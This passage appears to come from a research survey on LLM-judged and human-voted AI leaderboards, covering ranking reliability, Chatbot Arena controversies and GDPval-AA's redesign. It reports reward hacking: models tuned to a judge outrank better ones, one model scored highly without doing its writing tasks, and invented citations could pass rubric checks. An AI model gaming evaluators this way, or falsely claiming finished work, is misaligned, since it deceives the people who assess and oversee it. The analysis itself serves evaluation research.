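A high overall correlation can hide weak agreement on close pairs. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 pairs of models, of which 80 are less than two points apart. If the judge agrees with voters on 60% of the close pairs and 96% of the others, it agrees on 48 + 883 = 931 pairs, or 93%. That is a Kendall correlation of 0.86, which is high because close pairs are only 8% of the total.

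The two MixEval benchmarks have known answers, but their agreement with voters also drops sharply when the scores are close, so bias in LLM judges can't be the whole explanation. Random error often decides the order when two scores are nearly equal. Voters may also have had no clear preference between some of these models, in which case even a perfect judge would match their ranking only about half the time.

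The length correction raised agreement over all pairs but lowered it for close ones. Few pairs are that close, so the drop may be chance. Another possible explanation is that voters also liked longer answers, and the human ranking did not correct for this.

### Changing the judge

A win rate's margin of error usually covers only the choice of prompts, not the choice of judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% on the Arena-Hard leaderboard with one judge and 49.1% with another, and falls from second place to eighth. The difference of about 30 points is much larger than the stated margins of 2 and 2.5 points.

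Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured the effect of the judge more systematically. They had five current models judge the same 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each in both orders, and ranked the nine models that wrote the answers. People had already voted on every pair, so the judges and voters assessed the same answers.

| Judge | Kendall correlation with the voters' ranking | Model pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
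|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.78 | 4 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Luna's result may be unfairly low, because Luna ran with reasoning switched off while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly. Excluding Luna raises the median to 0.78, which is still below the prediction.

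The two cheap judges at the top of the table agreed with voters more than the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did, but their verdicts weren't necessarily more correct. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this.

Some of the disagreement came from preferences for particular companies. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But judges didn't always favour their own company's models. Haiku, also an Anthropic model, rated Anthropic's models lower than voters did, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured them. All five judges rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

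Collecting more verdicts doesn't help when the judge disagrees with people. The voters had a statistically clear preference in 23 pairs of models. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce that preference reliably for 22 of the 23 pairs. With Luna, even 100 verdicts weren't enough for 16 of them.

A developer without human votes might ask a second judge to confirm the result. Han and Kim found that this helped only when one of the judges was poor. Luna alone reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven of them. When they accepted Luna's conclusions only if Haiku agreed, seven of the remaining eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from confirming each other because they made the same single mistake, and agreement between two judges cannot reveal an error they share.

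### Changing the opponent

The choice of reference model also affects the ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the 750 prompts of the second version of Arena-Hard. Five judges compared every pair of models, about 866,000 comparisons in all, so the ranking could be worked out with each of the 22 as the reference.

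The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best reference model than with the worst, depending on the judge. When the five judges compared every pair of models, the best judge's correlation was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's, so the reference model can matter at least as much as the judge.

The worst reference model was o3, the strongest of the 22. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models lose to o3 on a prompt, that prompt can't show which of them is better. Very weak reference models have the opposite problem, because nearly every other model beats them. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best as references.

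This waste also limits how small a lead the benchmark can detect. Suppose that one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the reference model differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a standard one-sided test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. The benchmark as a whole then needs

number of prompts = 617 / I

where I is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ. With o3 as the reference model, I averaged 45%, which gives about 1,370 prompts. With o3-mini, the most informative reference model, it was 61%, which still gives about 1,010. Arena-Hard has 750.

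Using a fixed opponent also distorts rankings when the judges are human. Xu and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's ranking ten times, each time using only the votes that involved one chosen model. The correlations with the full ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, partly because each recalculation used far fewer votes. The correlation was lowest for GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model of AlpacaEval 2.0.

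Changing the reference model didn't make small leads reliable. Xu and colleagues tried 20 reference models on AlpacaEval, from weak to strong. For models under two points apart, the average correlation never exceeded 0.14 for any group of reference models. WildBench, another benchmark with an LLM judge, averages results against three reference models and had a higher correlation of 0.455 for such pairs. But its published scores include only 11 pairs that close, of which it ordered eight correctly, and using three reference models costs three times as much as using one.

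Kargi and Salinas compared models against many opponents instead of one fixed reference model. Eight LLM judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models on Chatbot Arena. The judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, but their ratings exaggerated the gaps between models, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low. The average error in a model's rating was 46 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 57%.

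The exaggeration arose largely because the usual method counts a narrow win the same as a large one. When Kargi and Salinas instead converted each score difference into a probability of winning, the average error fell to 18 points and the order of the models hardly changed. Even then, the intervals that should contain a model's human rating 90% of the time were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, which is too wide to separate models 10 or 20 points apart.

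### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how far apart the models were. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why distance protects a ranking from bias. Suppose a judge's preference for some feature adds 0.25 to the weaker model's strength:

| Win rate of the better model without the bias | Win rate with the bias | Does the better model still win? |
|---|---|---|
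| 70% | 64.5% | Yes |
| 52% | 45.8% | No |

The same bias is harmless in the first case but reverses the order in the second. This is probably why correcting for style changed Remeli and Hardt's results so little, since their models ranged from very weak to very strong. The human comparisons fit the same pattern. Kargi and Salinas found high correlations on an Arena dataset that includes weaker models. Lushtaku and colleagues found lower correlations on a later Arena dataset with only recent, strong models, though their estimates were very uncertain, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.87 for one judge.

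Judges' random mistakes also tend to occur where they have little effect on the overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested this on school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the two texts in a pair swapped positions, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their final rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was mostly undecided between similar texts but much more consistent on very different ones. Across six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on very different pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well, while consistency on similar pairs hardly predicted it.

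That is reassuring for someone who wants a rough ranking of 50 models, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to compare a model with close rivals. According to the paper, comparisons between close models will matter more on leaderboards of the best models.

How well win rates track real differences also depends on whether the judge can check the answers. In the repetition experiment, the flaw swayed the judge only when neither answer was more correct than the other. A judge can't check correctness this way on open-ended requests, so surface features could influence its choice more. High agreement with voters doesn't rule this out, since voters may be responding to the same features.

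Once a developer has trained a model for the judge, it can outrank a much more capable model. Feuer and colleagues saw a version of Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences, score above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. They attribute its score to long, didactic and blandly polite answers. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained against a judge scored about 90% in creative writing without doing the tasks, so even very poor work did not keep its score low.

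Sorting the evidence by these conditions shows where it is missing:

| Type of question | Trained for the judge? | Models far apart | Models close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Not deliberately | Mostly right with good judges (Remeli and Hardt) | Little evidence beyond the GSM8K check |
| Open-ended | Not deliberately | Close to voters' ranking with most judges (Kargi and Salinas) | Barely better than chance under two points (Xu and colleagues) |
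| Open-ended | Yes | Can be badly wrong (Liu and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Known answers | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

"Not deliberately" is partly an assumption, because most of the commercial models in these studies had some training on preferences, and their developers rarely say whether those preferences came from an LLM.

The last row shows the most important gap, because judges have done best on questions with known answers. Remeli and Hardt state that they didn't test models optimised to win comparisons. Someone could test this by training several models against a judge on such questions and checking whether the judge's ranking still followed their accuracy. The studies of human agreement compared chatbot answers, so they don't show how well a judge ranks models on long professional tasks like those in GDPval-AA.

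## Do human voters avoid the problem?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard treat Chatbot Arena's human ranking as the standard to match. If something distorts that ranking, a benchmark that reproduces the distortion looks better than one that avoids it.

Judges and voters can agree more while both become less accurate. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 across models, and the judge's score and the voters' rating each equal a model's quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. The score and the rating then correlate at 100 / 109 = 0.92, and each correlates with quality at 0.96. Now suppose developers discover a style that adds the same amount to both the score and the rating, and this amount also has a standard deviation of 10 across models, independent of quality. The score and the rating now correlate at 200 / 209 = 0.96, but each correlates with quality at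 only 0.69.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed study of distortions on Chatbot Arena. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere and several universities and research institutes, analysed data from January 2024 to April 2025 on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Cohere has a stake in the result because it competes on the leaderboard. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that the site was showing their model Aya Expanse less often than commercial ones.

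In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, accepted some of the study's recommendations and disputed several of its findings. Ion Stoica, an LMArena co-founder, told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis".

### Private tests before a launch

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer could test many variants, publish the score of the best one and keep the others secret. In comparisons scraped from the site between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs on the main site. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it launched Llama 4. The researchers found another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

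Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, counting image models, and said this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. LMArena also acknowledged that larger labs submit more models because they develop more, so a uniform rule still gives them more chances.

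The two sides disagree widely about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating found. Their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, while one with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6%.

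Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. If all the variants are equally good, the top scorer leads only by luck, and its lead will disappear as new votes come in. But if voters prefer some variants to others, the chosen one keeps its advantage however many people vote. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the tests help developers find their best models. However, the tests find the variant that voters like best, and its advantage could come from a more appealing style.

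Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise. But a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. With intervals this wide, the higher score from two identical entries would be about six points too high on average. The intervals for the two 32B versions also overlap slightly, so some of that 38-point gap may also be noise.

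LMArena's main change was a warning label. It first promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader label, which marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). New votes correct for luck, but a variant chosen for its style will keep its score after the label disappears.

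Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every private result permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Developers may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test is complete, though they can't stop a test of a model that is already public. In its *FAQ*, Arena defends the code names by arguing that companies test many versions anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say in which ones move forward.

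### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. In the launch post, Meta reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable model was a different version.

The operators objected within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they wrote that Meta had read their policy differently than they expected developers to, and that it should have said more plainly that the ranked model was a special version tuned to win people's votes. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. A Meta spokesperson described the model as a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with and that also did well on the Arena.

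LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experimental version had ranked above GPT-4o.

The comparisons gave some idea of what voters had liked. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI answers, the tuned model responded to "what time is it?" with a long message that used bullet points, bold type and emojis but did not answer the question.

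The votes for the experimental version were real, so its rating correctly described how often visitors preferred it. The rating misled readers because it appeared in the launch of a different version. The drop of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters, though the two versions may have differed in more than style.

Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score listed before its model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. The rule wouldn't stop a company from tuning a model for voters and then releasing that same model.

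### Who receives the votes and prompts

Every comparison also gives the developer of each model a prompt that a real visitor typed. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and the 41 models they classed as fully open source shared 8.9%.

These shares depend partly on how often the site shows each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the daily peaks were 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Running more private variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

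A developer's access to data also depended on who hosted its model. A developer that ran the model on its own servers saw every prompt the model received. If another company hosted the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from comparisons involving it.

LMArena disputed the figure for open models, giving their share as 40.9% and writing that the study had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The study does count open-weight models, but separately from fully open-source ones, and the two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's own. LMArena said it samples models unequally to give visitors better answers, showing the best models more often regardless of who made them.

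Arena now says that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Even if this keeps the ratings fair, the developer of a rarely shown model still receives fewer prompts than its competitors.

LMArena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, including 80% of commercial models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Retirement can distort ratings when visitors' questions change. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early has few votes on such prompts.

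Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with four simulated models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When most of the tasks changed from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models. The researchers invented the win probabilities, so the simulation shows that such an error is possible but does not measure its size on the real site. LMArena agreed to be clearer about retirement, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025.

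### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues then tested whether this data helps a model score well with an LLM judge. They took a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions and trained three copies for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

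GPT-4o compared each copy's answers on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers did not try to find the best mixture or training settings, so a company that did could probably raise the win rate further.

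They concluded that the improvement was specific to the Arena and didn't carry over to general ability. The evidence that it didn't carry over is thin, since MMLU is only one test and doesn't involve any writing. A model trained on real users' questions may have become better at answering such questions, which is useful to those users. Even so, a reader who saw only the two win rates might assume that the third copy was better all round, when it was no better on MMLU.

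LMArena objected that the experiment provides no evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. The objection is fair, because a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model trained this way would gain as much with voters. The result is still valid for Arena-Hard. Developers whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena collect the kind of data that raises a win rate with an LLM judge.

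### A leaderboard that sells evaluations

The operators turned the academic project into a company in April 2025. That September they began selling AI developers and other businesses analyses of visitors' feedback through a service called AI Evaluations. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that customers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). The company counts this as recurring revenue, but its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, not a fixed subscription. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's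 *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In a March 2026 podcast episode, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

LMArena says customers can't buy a rank. When it launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest and to keep the public leaderboard free. Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, describes the leaderboard as a charity and reports that developers can't pay to have a model added or removed. Arena has also published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations.

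None of the evidence suggests that Arena has changed a rating for a customer. Doing so would also be risky, because the service is worth little if people stop trusting the ranking. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules. Revenue grows with the amount of testing, so the strict limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues recommended could cost Arena money. Arena allowed private testing before it had a paid service, so money can't be the original reason for the policy, but it is now a reason to keep it.

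A customer can also gain an advantage without any favouritism. Detailed feedback on what voters like helps a developer improve its product, but it also helps it tune a model for the leaderboard. A company with more money can buy more of this feedback.

Arena's other defence is that visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't memorise the test. The Latent Space summary calls Arena "immune to overfitting", meaning that a model can't do well just because it was fitted to the test. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 conversations that Cohere's models had received between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Removing duplicates within a single month cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average.

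Most prompts on Chatbot Arena are new from one month to the next, which is an advantage over AlpacaEval's 805 fixed instructions. But a developer can learn what sort of answer visitors prefer without knowing the exact questions, and Llama 4 Maverick reached second place there even though the questions kept changing.

### Which errors voters share with LLM judges

Like LLM judges, voters prefer long and formatted answers, so Arena corrects its ratings for style. Voters can also miss factual errors. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge competes with Arena for customers, and its figure is surprisingly high given that Zheng and colleagues found that human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. But a visitor who asks a question out of curiosity has little reason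 to check the answer carefully.

Arena has begun to measure some of these failures separately. In October 2026 it added a ranking based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, IT之家 reported. People voting for the better answer can easily miss all three.

Human votes avoid self-preference and preference leakage. A voter has no related models to favour, and shares no training data with a model that would make its answers seem more familiar. Voters should also be harder to fool with answers that exploit one judge's weaknesses. The program that gave every prompt the same reply fooled AlpacaEval's judge, but someone who had asked for a dinner recipe would notice that the reply was unrelated.

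New votes also correct lucky scores, which a fixed benchmark can't do. If a model happens to suit AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, rerunning the test will give it nearly the same advantage. On the Arena, the advantage should fade as visitors ask other questions.

The Arena has its own problems, which a fixed test avoids. Every model on AlpacaEval answers the same instructions, so the operators can't show one model more often than another, and they can retest an old model if its developer still offers it. An open voting site also has to guard against people who recognise a model by its style and deliberately vote for it.

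Because of these differences, a benchmark's correlation with the Arena is a better check for some judge biases than for others. If an LLM judge favoured models related to it strongly enough to change the ranking, comparing that ranking with human votes should reveal the bias, because voters don't share it. The comparison is a poor check for a bias towards long, confident or attractively formatted answers, since voters may share that bias.

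## Which changes make a judge-scored leaderboard harder to distort, and what do they cost?

The operators of a judge-scored leaderboard can change its judge, its questions, its marking scheme or its entry rules. During 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the first three for GDPval-AA, its ratings of office work, so GDPval-AA is a good case for comparing those remedies.

### GDPval-AA and its single judge

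*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) describes tasks that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and paid experts to compare models' work with a professional's. Artificial Analysis wanted to rate hundreds of models, so it replaced the experts with an LLM.

The model under test works on an isolated computer, where it can run code and search the web, and submits finished files. Software converts the files into text and images. The judge sees the task and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Artificial Analysis then fits Elo ratings to all the results. Its co-founder George Cameron said in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, that the company couldn't report a percentage of correct answers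 because tasks such as making a marketing video have no correct answer.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version. Cameron said the company had tested it "pretty comprehensively" for agreement with human preferences. He also argued against self-preference by noting that Gemini 3 Pro didn't rank especially high as a contestant. This is weak evidence, because a judge could lift its own model from tenth place to seventh and the model still wouldn't rank especially high. A better test would compare the rating Gemini gets from itself with the rating it gets from other judges, as Awuni and colleagues did for older models.

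His co-founder, Micah Hill-Smith, argued that judging the files is very different from producing them, because the judge only has to pick which of two finished files better meets the task's criteria. That is a reason to expect accurate verdicts, but the judge could still prefer the way a related model lays out a spreadsheet.

In April 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, called GDPval-AA "not a good benchmark" that "needs to stop being reported". He wrote on X that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-generated report that quotes his post.

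Mollick's "nothing" is too strong. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that OpenAI's own experimental grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time on these tasks, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Artificial Analysis used a different judge, but the figures suggest that an LLM can judge such work nearly as well as a person. Mollick's objection is stronger for models with close scores, where one judge's preferences can decide the order, and for developers who have had the questions since 2025.

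### The revision of June 2026

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version. By October it had changed the rating scale again:

| | First version | Version 2 (June 2026) | Version 2.1 (by October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini alone | Rotating panel | One of three, drawn for each comparison |
| Fixed point of the scale | Not tied to human work | Human work at 1000 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 |
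| Turns allowed per task | 100 | 250 | 250 |

According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), a brief summary of Mollick's reaction, he complained that AI models were still judging answers to public questions and that it was unclear how the company had arrived at the human rating.

The new fixed point makes the ratings easier to read but no harder to distort. If Artificial Analysis adds 200 points to every rating, the gaps and predicted win rates stay the same. With the human rating set at 1000, buyers could see how models compare with professionals, provided the judges assess human work fairly. A judge that overrates polished formatting could rate a model above a professional whose plain report was more accurate.

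Version 2.1 also allows for judges' mistakes. It uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry model called Crowd-BT, which in its standard form is

probability that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Here p is the win probability that the two ratings imply, and q is the probability that the judge's verdict follows the ratings instead of reversing them. Artificial Analysis estimates the judges' quality from their past verdicts. If q is 0.9 and A leads by 200 points, p is 0.76 and the judge will pick A only 71% of the time. An ordinary fit would estimate a lead of about 154 points from those verdicts, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 200. But the formula assumes that mistakes are random, and a judge that always rewards headings makes systematic ones. If a model leads because of its headings, the correction increases that lead too.

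### What a panel of judges can and can't fix

A panel mainly protects against the peculiarities of a single judge. The current panel is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Only one of them judges each comparison, so the panel needs no more verdicts than a single judge would. Tasks with audio or video all go to Gemini, so the benchmark still has only one judge for those.

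Self-preference persists under this arrangement. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a typical model family gained 7.6 percentage points of win rate from its own judge. If the same held here, each of the three companies on the panel would get that gain in a third of its comparisons, or 2.5 points overall. That would turn an even match into a lead of about 17 Elo points over a company with no judge on the panel, such as Meta or Moonshot. In late November, the best models from Meta and Moonshot trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by less than that.

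The real bias may be much smaller. Artificial Analysis checked the three newer judges it uses for Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that it runs with the legal AI company Harvey, for self-preference and found "minimal bias". It averages all three judges' verdicts on every criterion, which costs three times as much as drawing one judge at random. Averaging reduces random error but leaves the expected bias the same as a random draw would.

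The evidence that panels rank models better than single judges is mixed. In Han and Kim's experiment, a majority vote of five judges matched voters' ranking better than three of its members did and worse than the other two. A panel therefore helps protect against choosing a bad judge when you don't know which one is bad. AutoBench, a ranking in which many models judge collectively, reports an 87% correlation with Artificial Analysis' main index, but this doesn't show that the panel did better than one good judge would have. No panel removes a preference that all its members share, and most of the judges Soumik tested favored formatting.

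Developers can adapt by training against several judges at once. Artificial Analysis publishes the names and reasoning settings of its judges, the software that runs the models is open source, and the 220 tasks are public, so a developer can build a close copy of GDPval-AA in-house and train against it.

### A judge that no developer trained against

Keeping the judge used for testing out of training should stop models from exploiting that judge's particular mistakes. Preference leakage also fell sharply when Li, Sun and colleagues used judges from an older series than the teacher models.

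Switching to a different judge doesn't always prevent distortion. The small Llama model that didn't do its writing tasks also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train it. Nobody has tested whether a judge from another company would have caught the problem.

The rule is also hard to enforce at the top of the leaderboard. The most capable judges come from companies whose models are being ranked, and those companies can use their own models as graders in training. A leaderboard could keep its judge's identity secret, but then outsiders couldn't reproduce the scores or check the judge for bias.

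### Private tasks and AA-Briefcase

Private tasks address a different problem, that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. In June 2026, a fifth of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall score, came from private test sets or tests with hidden answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share to 40% in September and gave preventing "gaming" as a reason. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised it to 60% and removed GDPval-AA, the largest component in June.

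Its main replacement is AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 private tasks in four long business projects. A model has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files. It has no internet access, so it can't look up a published solution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* offers a fifth project as a public sample that doesn't count towards the score.

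The leading models ranked differently on the public test, GDPval-AA, and the private one, AA-Briefcase. Counting each model once, at its best setting, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from third on the public test to seventh on the private one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from fourth to first. In the overall index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the October revision. One would expect these changes if some developers had tuned their models to public tests. But the new tests are also longer and harder, and the models that fell may simply be worse at such work.

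Private tasks are more expensive than public ones because experts have to write them, and outsiders can't inspect them for errors. They also become less useful over time. Artificial Analysis deleted 600 published questions from its test of factual knowledge, and it cut 30 of 70 physics problems from another test because seven leading models solved them every time. Each change of this kind makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

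Keeping the tasks private also gives only limited protection, because Artificial Analysis has to send them to a closed model to test it, usually through servers that the developer controls. The developer may promise not to keep the tasks, but Artificial Analysis has to trust that promise. As on Chatbot Arena, new questions don't stop a developer from learning what kind of work wins.

### Rubrics and known answers

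AA-Briefcase scores each submission in three ways. Judges check it against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether it reaches the right conclusion from the right evidence. They also compare it with another model's submission, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation. Artificial Analysis turns the pass-or-fail results into head-to-head matches, in which the submission that meets more criteria wins, and combines all three sets of results into one Elo rating.

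The criteria make it harder to win with an attractive document that gets the task wrong. Scoring presentation separately also shows readers how much of a model's lead comes from presentation. But presentation still counts towards the headline rating, and the comparison of analysis rewards the more "thorough" submission, which may again favour length.

Rubrics have gaps too. The judge applying AA-Briefcase's rubric sees the finished work but not the source files it cites. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a citation just because it can't open the source. A model could therefore pass some checks with an invented citation in the right format.

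Harvey LAB-AA shows how to close part of this gap. One judge lists statements in the submission that seem to contradict or go beyond the case documents, and another rechecks each one against those documents. If any serious invention remains, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey found that legal experts choosing between two otherwise complete answers cared a great deal about invented facts. The check doesn't cover citations of statutes and court decisions, so it would miss an invented precedent.

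Marking against detailed rubrics is expensive. Harvey's rubrics cover 120 tasks, with a median of 55 criteria per task, so three judges must give roughly 20,000 verdicts on each model. Lawyers also have to write and maintain the criteria.

A program that checks the result is harder still to fool. AutomationBench-AA, for instance, has models carry out office chores in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and similar software, and then code inspects the final state of each account. A confident summary earns nothing if the model never sent the email. After the October revision, the index depends much less on judges' preferences than it did in June, when GDPval-AA alone made up 20%:

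| How the work is marked | Share of the October index |
|---|---|
| Tests or programs, without an LLM judge | 40% |
| LLM compares the answer with a known one | 25% |
| LLM applies a rubric, in some cases along with tests | 20% |
| Rubric and pairwise comparison (AA-Briefcase) | 15% |

The choice of judge seems to matter less when the judge has something definite to check. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved a group of grading checks to a newer model in August, most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. On Arena-Hard, changing the judge changed Gemini 2.5's score by 30 points. The index averages many tests, which dilutes the effect of a new judge, so the real difference is smaller than these numbers suggest.

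Known answers can't cover everything, though. A program can confirm that a model sent an email to the right person but not that the email was tactful. Developers may also find flaws in the tests. The coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 scans each attempt for signs that the model looked up the solution, and scores the attempt zero if the model did.

### More opponents and wider margins

A fixed reference model can distort a ranking, as o3 did when Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it. GDPval-AA avoids this by comparing each model with many others. Judging every pair of 30 models would take 95,700 verdicts (435 pairs on each of 220 tasks), so Artificial Analysis starts with a varied sample of pairs and then concentrates on models with similar ratings.

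A verdict on a close match gives more information about the gap between two models' ratings. In the Bradley-Terry model, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a verdict on the even match gives almost three times as much information. The drawback is that every new model needs fresh comparisons with its closest rivals, and those can shift the rivals' ratings. To keep its overall index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the index when it adds a model.

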